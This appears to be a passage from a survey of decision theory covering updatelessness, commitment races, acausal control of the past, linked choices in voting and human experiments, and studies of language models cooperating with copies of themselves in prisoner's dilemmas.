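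It is then unclear what else she should forget. She refuses to pay if she forgets too little, but if she forgets everything, she must consider every predictor she might have met, including those who would reward people for refusing, and the best policy becomes very hard to identify. She would also forget who she is, which some regard as a route to impartiality.

The problem is worse when the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. Suppose the predictor asks for $1,000 because the digit is odd. To justify paying, the agent has to give weight to the possibility that the digit is even, although this is mathematically impossible. *Doubts about Updatelessness* uses a case like this to question whether full updatelessness is achievable.

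Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent briefly runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent uses the result to choose a policy, which specifies how to use whatever the inductor works out later. If the first run is too short, the agent's beliefs are still chaotic when it chooses, and if the run is too long, the agent already knows the digit and will refuse to pay. Demski says the method handles several of the standard problems but doesn't expect it to give the insights that a real solution would.

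An early standpoint can also lock in mistakes. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to do as well as possible by the standards of a given prior (the probabilities it starts with). But if the prior is bad, the agent may keep following a bad policy however much it learns. Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments for this reason. Meacham admits that his rule also gives an awkward result for an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so his rule requires her to go, even though she expects that she will drink.

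### Commitment races

Policies can include threats as well as promises. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, revenge would only leave her worse off, so carrying out the threat is irrational under standard game theory. UDT recommends revenge if people who take revenge are robbed rarely enough to make the policy worthwhile.

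But Bob can have a policy too. If he will steal no matter what Alice threatens, and she can foresee this, she gains nothing by threatening him. Each therefore benefits from settling on a policy before the other does, and from not letting the other's policy influence it. Agents who hurry to bind themselves for this reason are in a commitment race.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which the better predictor ends up with less money. A human and an agent that can simulate him perfectly each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent will predict his choice, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9.

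The agent could avoid this by refusing to respond to what it foresees, but its opponent might refuse as well. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that two updateless agents are then back to playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Slepnev's game, suppose each player thinks the other will write 1 with probability p and will otherwise write 5. Writing 5 guarantees $5, while writing 9 earns 9p dollars on average. If both players think p is above 5/9, or about 56%, both write 9 and get nothing. Each has chosen well given its own prior, but the two priors may not be compatible.

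In a bargain, both sides would do better under many possible agreements than in conflict, but they disagree about which to choose. The prisoner's dilemma lacks this problem, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such races. Soto is unconvinced, because agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash.

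One suggestion is that agents should demand a fair share and reject offers more often the more unfair they are. This works if nearly everyone does it, or if others adjust their demands in response. But an agent that expects most others to give in may commit to a larger demand and ignore how they would respond.

Yudkowsky has proposed that each side also prepare a list of fallback offers. An agent that thinks 100 each is fair might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then 96 and 98. Agents with somewhat different ideas of fairness should reach agreement somewhere along their lists. Both lose a little, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand. An agent may still refuse to take part if it is confident that the other would back down without the procedure, because agreeing to it would remove the danger of a damaging conflict, and the other might then demand more. The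 other could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the agent had stayed out.

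## Whether a choice can control the past

An agent who one-boxes does so to get money that the predictor had already either put in the box or left out. Followers of UDT can describe this as keeping to a good policy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, makes the bolder claim that an agent can control events she has no causal contact with, including some in the past.

### Changing, causing and controlling

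Carlsmith does not think anyone can change the past. If a person's fridge held milk at noon on Monday, she can replace the milk with juice by Friday, but she cannot on Friday make the fridge have held juice at noon on Monday. He also does not think that choices cause earlier events.

Carlsmith's claim concerns acausal control. Suppose an agent is free to perform either of two acts, and some earlier fact holds if she performs one but not if she performs the other. By choosing between them, she settles whether that fact held all along. Carlsmith thinks this control matters in practice because she can sensibly choose an act for the sake of the earlier fact.

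Carlsmith's first example involves distance instead of time. Two copies of a deterministic program are in identical simulated rooms, light-years apart, and each has a whiteboard. If one copy writes nonsense on her board, the same nonsense appears on the other, though no signal could have passed between them. Even if she were offered ten million dollars to make the boards differ, she would fail, however arbitrarily she acted. Carlsmith concludes that, for practical purposes, she decides what appears on the distant board.

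Now suppose the copying took place on Monday and the copies choose on Friday whether to cooperate. Given Friday's inputs, the program's state on Monday could lead to only one choice. Whichever choice she makes, it was already true on Monday that this state would lead to it. She can check this afterward by running a sealed backup from Monday on the same inputs and seeing that it makes the same choice.

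Some philosophers use such facts to argue against free will. If the earlier state allows only one act, then being free to do either would mean being free to choose the earlier state, which seems absurd. Carlsmith accepts the inference but doesn't find its conclusion absurd. He is a compatibilist, so he thinks an act can be free even if earlier events determined it. Compatibilists hold that people decide what they will do tomorrow, even in a deterministic world where the past already fixes it. Carlsmith thinks deciding a fact about the past may not be much more puzzling.

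In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher extends the idea a billion years into the past. He defines a property that the whole universe has at a given moment if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had that property a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand. He thinks he has exactly as much choice about that property as about his hand. Someone who kept her hand down because the past can't be changed would be reasoning like a fatalist, since in a deterministic universe the future can't be changed either.

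Leading to a raised hand is a peculiar property, because a vast number of exact arrangements of particles share it and need have nothing else in common. Drescher cannot decide in the same way whether some ancient volcano erupted. The examples so far therefore support control only over facts that are tied to the choice itself, and such facts rarely matter. In Newcomb's problem, one of them matters because the predictor has made a million dollars depend on it.

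### Betting on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a case in which such facts matter without a predictor. He calls it "Betting on the Past" in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition, P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand. She is certain that determinism is true, and she believes she is free to take either bet.

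| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1 (raise hand)** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **Bet 2 (lower hand)** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Both are bets that P is true, but Bet 1 has better terms. It leaves her $9 better off in either column, and nothing she does now can affect the world of 10 million BC. If p is the probability she gives to P, CDT values the bets as follows:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1.
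- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

At p = 50%, Bet 1 is worth $4.50 and Bet 2 is worth −$4.50, so CDT recommends Bet 1.

But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The $10 outcomes never occur, so EDT compares a certain loss of $1 with a certain gain of $1 and recommends Bet 2. A bookmaker could win $1 from a follower of CDT each time she agreed to play.

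Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The defenders of CDT among them insisted that CDT must also recommend it. By contrast, many people defend two-boxing even against an infallible predictor. The case also requires nothing stranger than a belief in determinism, which many sensible people hold.

A defender of CDT could reply that if determinism is true, Suzie isn't free and has no decision to make. Ahmed answers with a version of the case in which the laws involve chance. Suppose some fact about the distant past holds for 20% of people who take the first bet and 80% of people who take the second. The first bet pays $3 if the fact holds and loses $1 if not. The second pays $1 if the fact holds and loses $3 if not. The first is $2 better either way, so CDT recommends it, yet people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take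 the second gain 20 cents.

Ahmed concludes that an agent should think of a decision as a choice between whole histories with different pasts, rather than between futures that branch from a shared past.

### Holding the past or the laws fixed

The difficulty resembles the consequence argument, which holds that free will and determinism are incompatible. Nobody has a choice about the remote past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything anyone does, so nobody has a choice about anything they do. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* finds the same conflict in CDT. An agent controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But if determinism is true, holding both fixed leaves her with only one option.

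Lewis denies that the actual laws would still have held if Suzie had acted differently. Suppose she in fact lowers her hand. On his account, the nearest possible world in which she raises it matches ours until just before she acts. Then a "small miracle" breaks the actual laws, perhaps by making an extra neuron fire. P is still true in that world because the distant past is the same, so she would have won $10. Ahmed objects that she could win the $10 only if a miracle happened. By taking Bet 1, she is in effect betting at ten to one that the laws of nature are about to fail, though she is certain that they will not.

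A companion case, Betting on the Laws, makes the point without odd propositions about the past. Alice must affirm or deny a deterministic law that she has strong evidence for, and she wants only to speak the truth. Suppose the law is true and she affirms it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, a miracle would have broken the law and her denial would have been true. Now suppose the law is true and she denies it. Affirming it would also have required a miracle, so her affirmation would have been false. CDT therefore recommends that she deny a law she believes.

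Dorr (2016) argues in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that if Suzie had acted differently, the laws of nature would have been the same and the past would have been very slightly different all the way back. Lewis doubted that this was possible without large changes to history, since small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that in the best deterministic theories of physics, a small enough initial difference stays small for any chosen length of time. History could therefore have gone almost exactly as it did until just before Suzie's choice.

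Dorr also argues that Lewis's miracles have strange consequences in ordinary life. He imagines Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a law that is true and deterministic. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his career would have rested on a mistake. Frank could also console himself about anything foolish he did by thinking that if he had not done it, his life's work would have been wrong.

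If the distant past would have been different had Suzie acted differently, a counterfactual version of CDT recommends Bet 2. Drescher would also be right that the ancient universe would have had the property he describes if he raised his hand and lacked it otherwise. But this does little to support cooperation. Dorr still defends two-boxing on the usual grounds. The past depends on an agent's choice only in minute physical details, which do not include the contents of a box or, presumably, a twin's earlier choice.

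Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Dorr's solution faces a similar problem. The payoffs stay the same, but the agent now bets on whether the laws and the world's actual state at noon yesterday together determine that she will not raise her arm. According to Dorr, the laws would have been the same if she had acted differently. The bet would also still have been about that same state, so whether the proposition is true does not vary with her act, and the bet that is certain to lose again dominates.

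Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines an account on which, if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would not have been broken and the universe's initial conditions would have been the same. By Dorr's reasoning, these two claims together seem to entail that she would not have chosen differently, so anyone who accepts both has to reject that inference.

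### An illusion of control?

Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that cases like these involve an "illusion of control". In one of his examples, a perfect predictor has put $100 in each of two boxes if it expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 in each if it expected her to take the right one. Under EDT, she would pay up to $90 to take the left box. A friend who can see inside finds the same amount in both boxes and thinks the payment is a waste. The agent controls what she has reason to believe about the boxes' contents, and she mistakes this for control over the contents themselves.

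Gallow thinks the same is true of knowledge that comes from the future. Santa has left a toy for one of two sisters and a lump of coal for the other. An oracle who can see the future reveals that the gift one sister is about to decorate with a sticker contains the toy. She can't affect what is in her own gift by putting the sticker on it, however tempting that is, and anyone who had looked inside would see no point in paying to do so.

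The friend is less help in Betting on the Past. If she knew that P was true and understood what it meant, she could work out that Suzie would take Bet 2. She might wish that Suzie would take Bet 1 and win $10, but she would know that Suzie wouldn't. Her advice would be useful only if Suzie could act on it while P remained true, which is the point in dispute. Gallow can reply that his own example also has a perfect predictor, and that paying the $90 there still looks pointless.

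Some defenders of CDT would simply take Bet 1. Lewis's reply to one-boxers is available to them: people who take Bet 1 could only have lost $1 or $10, and they chose the smaller loss. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, has no strong intuition about the case, but to him it looks like Newcomb's problem, and he leans toward the choice that Ahmed considers absurd. He suspects that Ahmed's audiences were judging a different case, for two reasons:

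- People naturally hear P as the claim that the past will cause Suzie to lower her hand. She can make that claim false by raising her hand, so CDT recommends Bet 2.
- The bookmaker would presumably settle the bets by watching her hand. Her winnings would then depend on what she does now, and CDT would again recommend Bet 2.

CDT recommends Bet 1 only if the payment depends on the ancient state itself, and few people have intuitions about that. This weakens the evidence from Ahmed's informal poll, but Schwarz agrees that Alice should affirm the law she believes in. He is tempted to say there is no fact about what to do in either case. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, instead propose repairing CDT, either by letting agents consider impossible worlds or by describing the decisions differently.

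### When facts beyond one's influence settle the choice

Kment proposes a rule that combines EDT and CDT. An agent's decision has no causal effect on some facts, including the laws and, barring backward causation, the past. On this rule, she should follow EDT if she is certain that such facts determine her act, and CDT if she is certain that they don't. Otherwise, she should take a weighted average of the two theories' assessments, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks it is that such facts determine her act.

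Suzie is certain of determinism, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, EDT favors one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000. If the evidential and causal assessments have the same weights for both acts, one-boxing comes out ahead once the evidential weight is about 0.1%. Two deterministic copies who know what they are would cooperate, because their earlier state and program determine what they do. They would not need to believe they control anything in the past.

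It is odd, though, that the right choice should depend on a belief in determinism. Two people might face equally reliable predictors, and one might have to take one box and the other both, because only the first believes that the past determines her choices.

### Trial runs with play money

Carlsmith's other main argument for acausal control comes from Drescher's *Good and Real*. Suppose an agent can play Newcomb's problem with play money as often as she likes before the real game. The opaque box is full whenever she takes it alone and empty whenever she takes both. She tries to fool the predictor by reaching for one box and lunging for the other at the last moment, or by counting the letters in a sentence she has just made up to decide, but she never succeeds. After a while it feels as though she fills the box by deciding to. When the real game starts, she already knows what each choice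 leads to.

A two-boxer can accept every result of the trials and still appeal to dominance in each round. But the trials are important because they test whether the link holds when the agent varies her reasons at will.

In the smoking lesion problem, the correlation between smoking and the lesion probably would not hold if the agent could experiment. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and she lives a million trial lives without ever smoking. If the correlation held, she would almost never have the lesion. Either the correlation breaks down when she experiments, or her choice controls whether she is born with the lesion, in which case not smoking no longer looks foolish. In XOR blackmail, she would learn from trial runs to refuse to pay, because she would see that her choice affects only how many letters she receives.

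The argument requires a predictor that can predict even choices made on a whim. Carlsmith admits that near copies would soon start choosing differently if they were only playing. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices match when real money is at stake, but then something other than the trial runs must persuade them.

### Who does the controlling?

Nate Soares, one of the developers of FDT, agrees that twins should cooperate but thinks Carlsmith's account of the whiteboards misidentifies the agent. Carlsmith assumes that "you" refers to one of the two copies, who then mysteriously moves the other. Soares thinks that if two copies have had exactly the same experiences, there is no further fact about which of them is you. In his view, you are in both rooms, so you write on both boards without acting at a distance.

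Exact copies are rare, so Soares distinguishes a person from her decision procedure, which is only a small part of her. A predictor might fail to predict what she will draw on a whiteboard but easily predict that she will one-box. Likewise, two strangers who recognize the same simple game may do the same short calculation and make the same move. Soares would say that the calculation governs both strangers and that neither controls the other.

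On his view, a procedure can affect what happens after anything runs it, including a predictor's model. It can therefore affect things that happened before a particular person chose, but nothing that happened before it first ran. Nothing was running Drescher's decision procedure a billion years ago, so by raising his hand he would control nothing about the universe at that time.

Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his whole self, so a distant creature that shared only his decision procedure would still seem to him like someone else. This disagreement affects how far control reaches into the past, but the case for cooperation does not depend on it. In one of Carlsmith's variations, the copying process alters the twin's values, so one wants a flourishing world and the other wants paperclips. Although they are hardly the same person, he thinks each still has a reason to cooperate if their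 choices are linked closely enough and mutual cooperation benefits each of them enough.

### The prison guards

Carlsmith tests his view on a less tidy case. Someone reading about prison camps in the First World War hopes that the guards were as kind as the historical record allows. She and the guards are human, with similar genes and broadly similar influences. He asks whether this similarity gives her a reason to be kinder to people today, on the grounds that her kindness would be evidence that the guards were kind.

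Some may object that it makes no sense to try to improve the past, but anyone who accepts the Monday example has already given up that objection. For them, the remaining question is whether the link is strong enough. Under EDT, even a tiny link could count. If her being kind raised by one in a million the probability that each of 10,000 guards was kind, she could expect 0.01 more kind guards.

But, as in the tickle defense, she may already know enough about human nature and her own character that she learns nothing new about the guards from one more kind act. The link is weaker still if she is kind because of an argument about acausal control, since her choice is then mainly evidence about people moved by such arguments, and few guards can have been among them. FDT would require the guards' decisions to depend on the same computation as hers, and shared genes do not establish that.

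Trial runs support the same conclusion. If she could replay her life and be kind or cruel on a whim, it is hard to believe that the guards' conduct would change each time to match. The guards' case therefore seems closer to the smoking lesion than to the whiteboards. Carlsmith leaves the case open and advises against using such reasoning to justify doing things that look foolish by ordinary standards.

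### Does cooperation need control of the past?

Twins can cooperate without controlling the past. They may well choose at the same moment, and an agent who follows EDT needs only the evidence her choice gives about her twin's. The idea of control can itself seem unnecessary. Carlsmith points out that one-boxing and cooperating are both policies an agent would want to commit to from some earlier standpoints, even if all causation is ordinary. Even an agent who follows CDT would commit to cooperating with copies of herself made later. If she keeps to that policy, she may sound as though she is trying to control her twin, but she need not believe that she is.

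This works less well for agents who have no shared origin. If two strangers, a woman and a man, grew up on different continents, nothing she resolved in advance would have affected him. Adopting a policy of cooperation looks good to her only if she expects his policy to match hers, and she cannot cause that match. She therefore still relies on an acausal link between their policies, though she hoped to avoid relying on one between their acts. Even then, his choice only needs to be linked to hers, whether he chooses before her, after her or at the same time.

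## How alike two agents must be for their choices to be linked

Two exact copies with the same inputs will choose alike. Real agents differ in what they know, what they want and how they think, and any of these differences can weaken the link between their choices. EDT recommends cooperating only if the probability that the agents choose alike exceeds a threshold, which depends on the game. The threshold is barely above one half with the twins' usual payoffs, but 0.999 when mutual cooperation pays little.

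### What weakens the link

A difference between two agents matters only if it affects the reasoning behind their choices. If one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, the difference may lead them to draw different pictures on a whiteboard. But hat color is no reason to cooperate or defect, so they will very likely still make the same move.

Some differences in information weaken the link between choices more. Suppose one twin sees a light that signals that the other has already chosen, without revealing the choice, and the other saw no such light. If she defects because of the light, her defection is good evidence of what her twin would have done after seeing a light, but poor evidence of what her twin did, because her twin had no light to reason about. If she sees the move itself, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it, which is why a follower of EDT defects once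 the envelopes are open.

Two agents' choices can be linked even if their values differ, as Carlsmith's example of a twin who wants paperclips illustrates, but the difference can change what each twin concludes. Suppose both twins start out 90% confident that their choices will match. That is enough for a twin with the usual payoffs to cooperate. But if the other twin gains so little from mutual cooperation that she would need to be 99.9% confident, she will defect. Once the first twin realizes this, her own cooperation is no longer evidence that the other will cooperate, so she should defect too.

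If someone cooperates because of an argument about EDT, her choice is linked mainly to the choices of others who find such arguments persuasive. Even that link may be weak, because it depends on how similar their decision procedures are. As DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a problem differently or approximate the theory's ideal in different ways.

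### How many votes is one vote evidence for?

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* suggests that voting may be the most realistic problem of this kind, because a large electorate probably contains at least some people similar to any given voter. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to vote for her party. Let n be the number of fellow supporters who resemble her, and let d be how much likelier each of them is to vote if she votes than if she stays home. Counting her own, her vote is evidence for this many extra votes:

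1 + n × d

If 10,000 supporters resemble her, and each is 63% likely to vote if she does and 60% likely if she doesn't, the expected number of votes is 1 + 10,000 × 0.03 = 301 higher if she votes. She should not count the 6,000 supporters she would expect to vote even if she stayed home.

Suppose each extra vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, a win is worth $10,000 to her, and voting costs her $5 worth of time. Her own vote is worth one cent, so under CDT she stays home. Under EDT, the 301 votes are worth $3.01, so she still stays home. She would vote only if her choice were evidence for more than 500 votes.

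She must also subtract any votes for the other side. If 8,000 of its supporters resemble her in the same way, her vote is evidence for 240 votes against her party. The net gain is then 61 votes, worth 61 cents.

How large d is depends on what she already knows. If she knew nothing about turnout among people like her and thought every rate equally likely, she could treat her choice as a sample of one. She would then expect two thirds of the others to vote if she voted and one third if she didn't. That makes d one third, so her vote would be evidence for about 3,334 votes. But if she has learned what m similar people did, d falls to 1/(m + 3). If she knows what 997 of them did and there are 10,000 others she has not heard about, d is 0.001 and her vote is evidence for only 11 votes.

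The number of linked votes also depends on her reasons for voting. Suppose she would vote only because of this calculation, and 200 of her party's supporters decide in the same way. Even if all 200 are certain to do whatever she does, the total is 201 votes, worth $2.01. The far larger group who vote out of habit or duty are not counted, because the result of her calculation is no evidence about whether they will vote.

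An altruist may have reason to vote even if her choice isn't linked to anyone else's. A commenter on *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* notes that voting in a close race can be well worth an altruist's time on causal grounds. If the woman thinks a win would bring $100 to each of a million fellow citizens, and cares about them as much as herself, her vote is worth $100.

### Do people already coordinate this way?

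The post argues that ordinary people use acausal reasoning whenever they defend voting by saying that democracy would collapse if everyone stayed home. In its view, they mean that their own decision is correlated with those of many people who share their views. It explains recycling similarly, and suggests that dieters feel bad about a single lapse because it is a sign that their future selves will lapse too. By contrast, almost nobody pays extra tax voluntarily, even among those who want higher taxes. According to the post, this is because hardly anyone pays extra, so one person doing it is no evidence that many others will.

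Several commenters prefer simpler explanations. One says that voting is normal and paying extra tax isn't, and that people use the argument about "everyone" to justify what they would have done anyway. Another thinks the influence is causal, since published turnout figures show future voters how seriously others take elections. The post's author replies that recycling sends no such signal, because few people know how much their town recycles. A third commenter compares habitual voters to rocks with "Vote" painted on them, and still counts this as coordination. But if nothing could have changed what the rocks do, nobody's deliberation is linked to it.

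DiGiovanni questions whether choices are still linked once people take their own motives into account. He is replying to Soares, who holds that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. For instance, a job candidate's demeanor affects both how boldly she acts and how much the interviewer likes her, so bold behavior and good impressions tend to go together. But if a shy candidate notices her shyness and acts boldly only because of a theory about acausal influence, then by the tickle defense her boldness is little evidence that she has made a good impression. Resolving in advance to be bold may help her, but only by causing her to look more confident. The dieter's benefit could also be purely causal, since keeping to a diet today helps to form a habit.

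DiGiovanni assumes only that people know themselves well enough to remove any link strong enough to act on, not that they know themselves perfectly. Whether they do is an empirical question, and neither side offers measurements. In the most promising reply, another commenter suggests that two people can coordinate without modeling each other if both follow the same simple idea. That could link strangers who have little else in common, but only if the idea determines what both of them do. Someone who is wondering whether to follow the idea this time is deciding by some other means, so her decision may be weak evidence of what people who follow it without deliberating will do.

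### Experiments with people

Psychologists have tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, had 38 students hold an arm in painfully cold water before and after exercising. Between the two trials, some students heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it for less time. Most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart, and only nine admitted trying to change it.

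In a second experiment, students imagined that they supported Party A in a country with four million supporters of each of two parties and four million non-aligned voters. Some read that the election would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. Others read that supporters of both parties would turn out equally and the non-aligned voters would decide the result. In both versions, experts expected a margin of 200,000 to 400,000 votes, so no single vote could matter. Students who read that supporters' turnout would be decisive were more willing to vote, and they saw a bigger difference between Party A's chances if they voted and its chances if they abstained.

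The students behaved as if n × d were larger in the first version. Quattrone and Tversky called this the "voter's illusion", but if a student's choice is evidence of what other supporters will do, a follower of EDT would deny that it is an illusion. The experiment cannot settle this because the country was imaginary, so there was no real turnout to compare with the students' expectations.

In *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky had 80 Princeton students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a different opponent each time. Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points and mutual defection 30. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. Students usually chose without knowing the opponent's move, but sometimes they learned it first.

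| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% |

In about a quarter of the cases where a student faced the same game under all three conditions, the student defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 students a version of Newcomb's problem with a computer program as the predictor, and 65% took one box.

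EDT recommends this pattern when the players' choices are closely enough linked. But the students may have reached it in other ways. When they don't know the other player's move, they may think about what would be best for both players, whereas knowing the move makes them focus on their own payoff. Shafir and Tversky suggest "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the other player, though they don't really believe they can.

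The pattern also doesn't show that cooperating was rational. With these payoffs, cooperating is rational under EDT only if the average match probability is above 57%. If a player's opponents cooperate 37% of the time whatever she does, the average is 50%. She would earn 43.5 points per game by cooperating and about 50.4 by defecting, so defecting would be rational under both EDT and CDT.

### Agents that can see how similar they are

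Artificial agents can be much more alike than people, because many of them may run the same program, and they may be able to tell that they are alike. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study a game in which two players each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Before it moves, each program sees a single number measuring how different the two programs are.

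In one example, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator nothing. Each player sets a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than this. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers hers to 0.9 in the hope of sometimes defecting alone:

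- The gap is now 0.1, so her program cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time.
- The other program cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time.
- She expects 3 × 0.9 for the other's cooperation, plus 1 × 0.2 for her own defection. The total is 2.9, less than the 3 she had before.

She has no reason to lower her threshold, even if she follows CDT, because her choice of program affects the number the other program receives. Visible similarity can therefore support cooperation without any acausal link. It does not guarantee cooperation, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. When Oesterheld and his coauthors trained randomly initialized programs to respond to each other, the programs generally ended up defecting. Programs that had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents reached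 partial cooperation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that would cooperate without seeing any such number. A standard learning agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its acts, but does not predict the acts themselves. An "embedded" agent uses one model to predict both. If this model represents another agent as similar, the embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. It therefore reasons as EDT recommends and cooperates with its twin.

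Such an agent can expect others to be like it before it has met any of them, because it starts with a preference for simpler hypotheses, and a world with two agents of the same kind takes less information to describe than a world with two unrelated ones. Meulemans and his coauthors prove that, under certain conditions, these agents settle into patterns of play in which each does as well as possible given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are. But those beliefs could still be wrong about choices the agents never make. In the fullest version of the theory, the agent also considers every computable world, which no real machine could do.

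A follow-up paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), applies these ideas to the large models behind current AI systems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that the language-model agents in that paper infer how similar they are from records of past interactions.

### Language models that play against copies

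Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length first. Knowing that the other player is a copy can change this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models only that the other player was running the same model. They scored each pair's joint payoff from 0, for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, to 1, for the best possible outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.6 Luna scored around 0.5, and most of the smaller open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game.

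Similarity hurt players in games where they had to choose different actions. Several small models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result of −1, because both copies kept making the same choice. Two copies that each tossed a coin would differ half the time. The smaller models also did much worse in teams, particularly when each member had three actions instead of two.

Language models seem to respond to the expected link between choices rather than to kinship. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

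*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests how similarly another player must reason before a language model cooperates with it. Each of nine models was told to earn as many points as possible in a prisoner's dilemma and given a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similarly the other player reasons. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, but never at higher scores. The older GPT-4o chose almost at random at every score. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and the models tested were mostly cheaper ones rather than the strongest available.

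The right threshold depends on what a score of, say, 70% means. In this game, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Let b be the score, read as the probability that the other player does the same as the model:

- If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%.
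- If the other player otherwise does the opposite, defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b), so cooperating is better only when b is above 75%.

The models usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second. They also responded to the stakes. Making the other player's cooperation worth 3 or 7 points more lowered the first threshold to 20% or 11%, respectively. Three of the five models tested then cooperated almost every time once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%.

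In their written reasoning, they aimed to maximize their own points in nearly every condition and rarely showed concern for the players' total payoff, which suggests they were not simply being kind. As the score rose, arguments like Hofstadter's became more common, appearing in up to 96% of the samples.

### Attitudes toward decision theory

Whether models accept such arguments may depend on how capable they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favor EDT more. Oesterheld and other researchers first noticed this trend in earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a newer test, DTBench, that measures skill and attitude separately. Of its questions about Newcomb-like problems, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 are disputed, such as whether to one-box. A model can work out correctly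 what each theory recommends without favoring any of them. A trend toward EDT among capable models is only weak evidence that EDT is correct, since models learn from human writing and later training can change their views.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) gives an example of such training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose a model plays against itself with the payoffs above and cooperates 80% of the time. It earns an average of 1.6 points when it cooperates and 2.6 when it defects, so training strengthens defection and the reasoning that led to it. The model would earn 2 points per game if it always cooperated, but training pushes it toward always defecting, which earns 1. After such training, the language model Kimi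 K2.6 favored CDT more than before.

The training compares single attempts with the model's general tendency held fixed, much as causal decision theory compares acts with the twin's choice held fixed. Comparing whole policies would favor cooperation.

### Can a similarity score be trusted?

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of what the other player will do, and language models are poor at checking this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, models cooperated about as readily when the score came from a personality test as when it came from questions on Newcomb-like problems. Even scores based on coin tosses swayed some models. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized these scores as noise, and they still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

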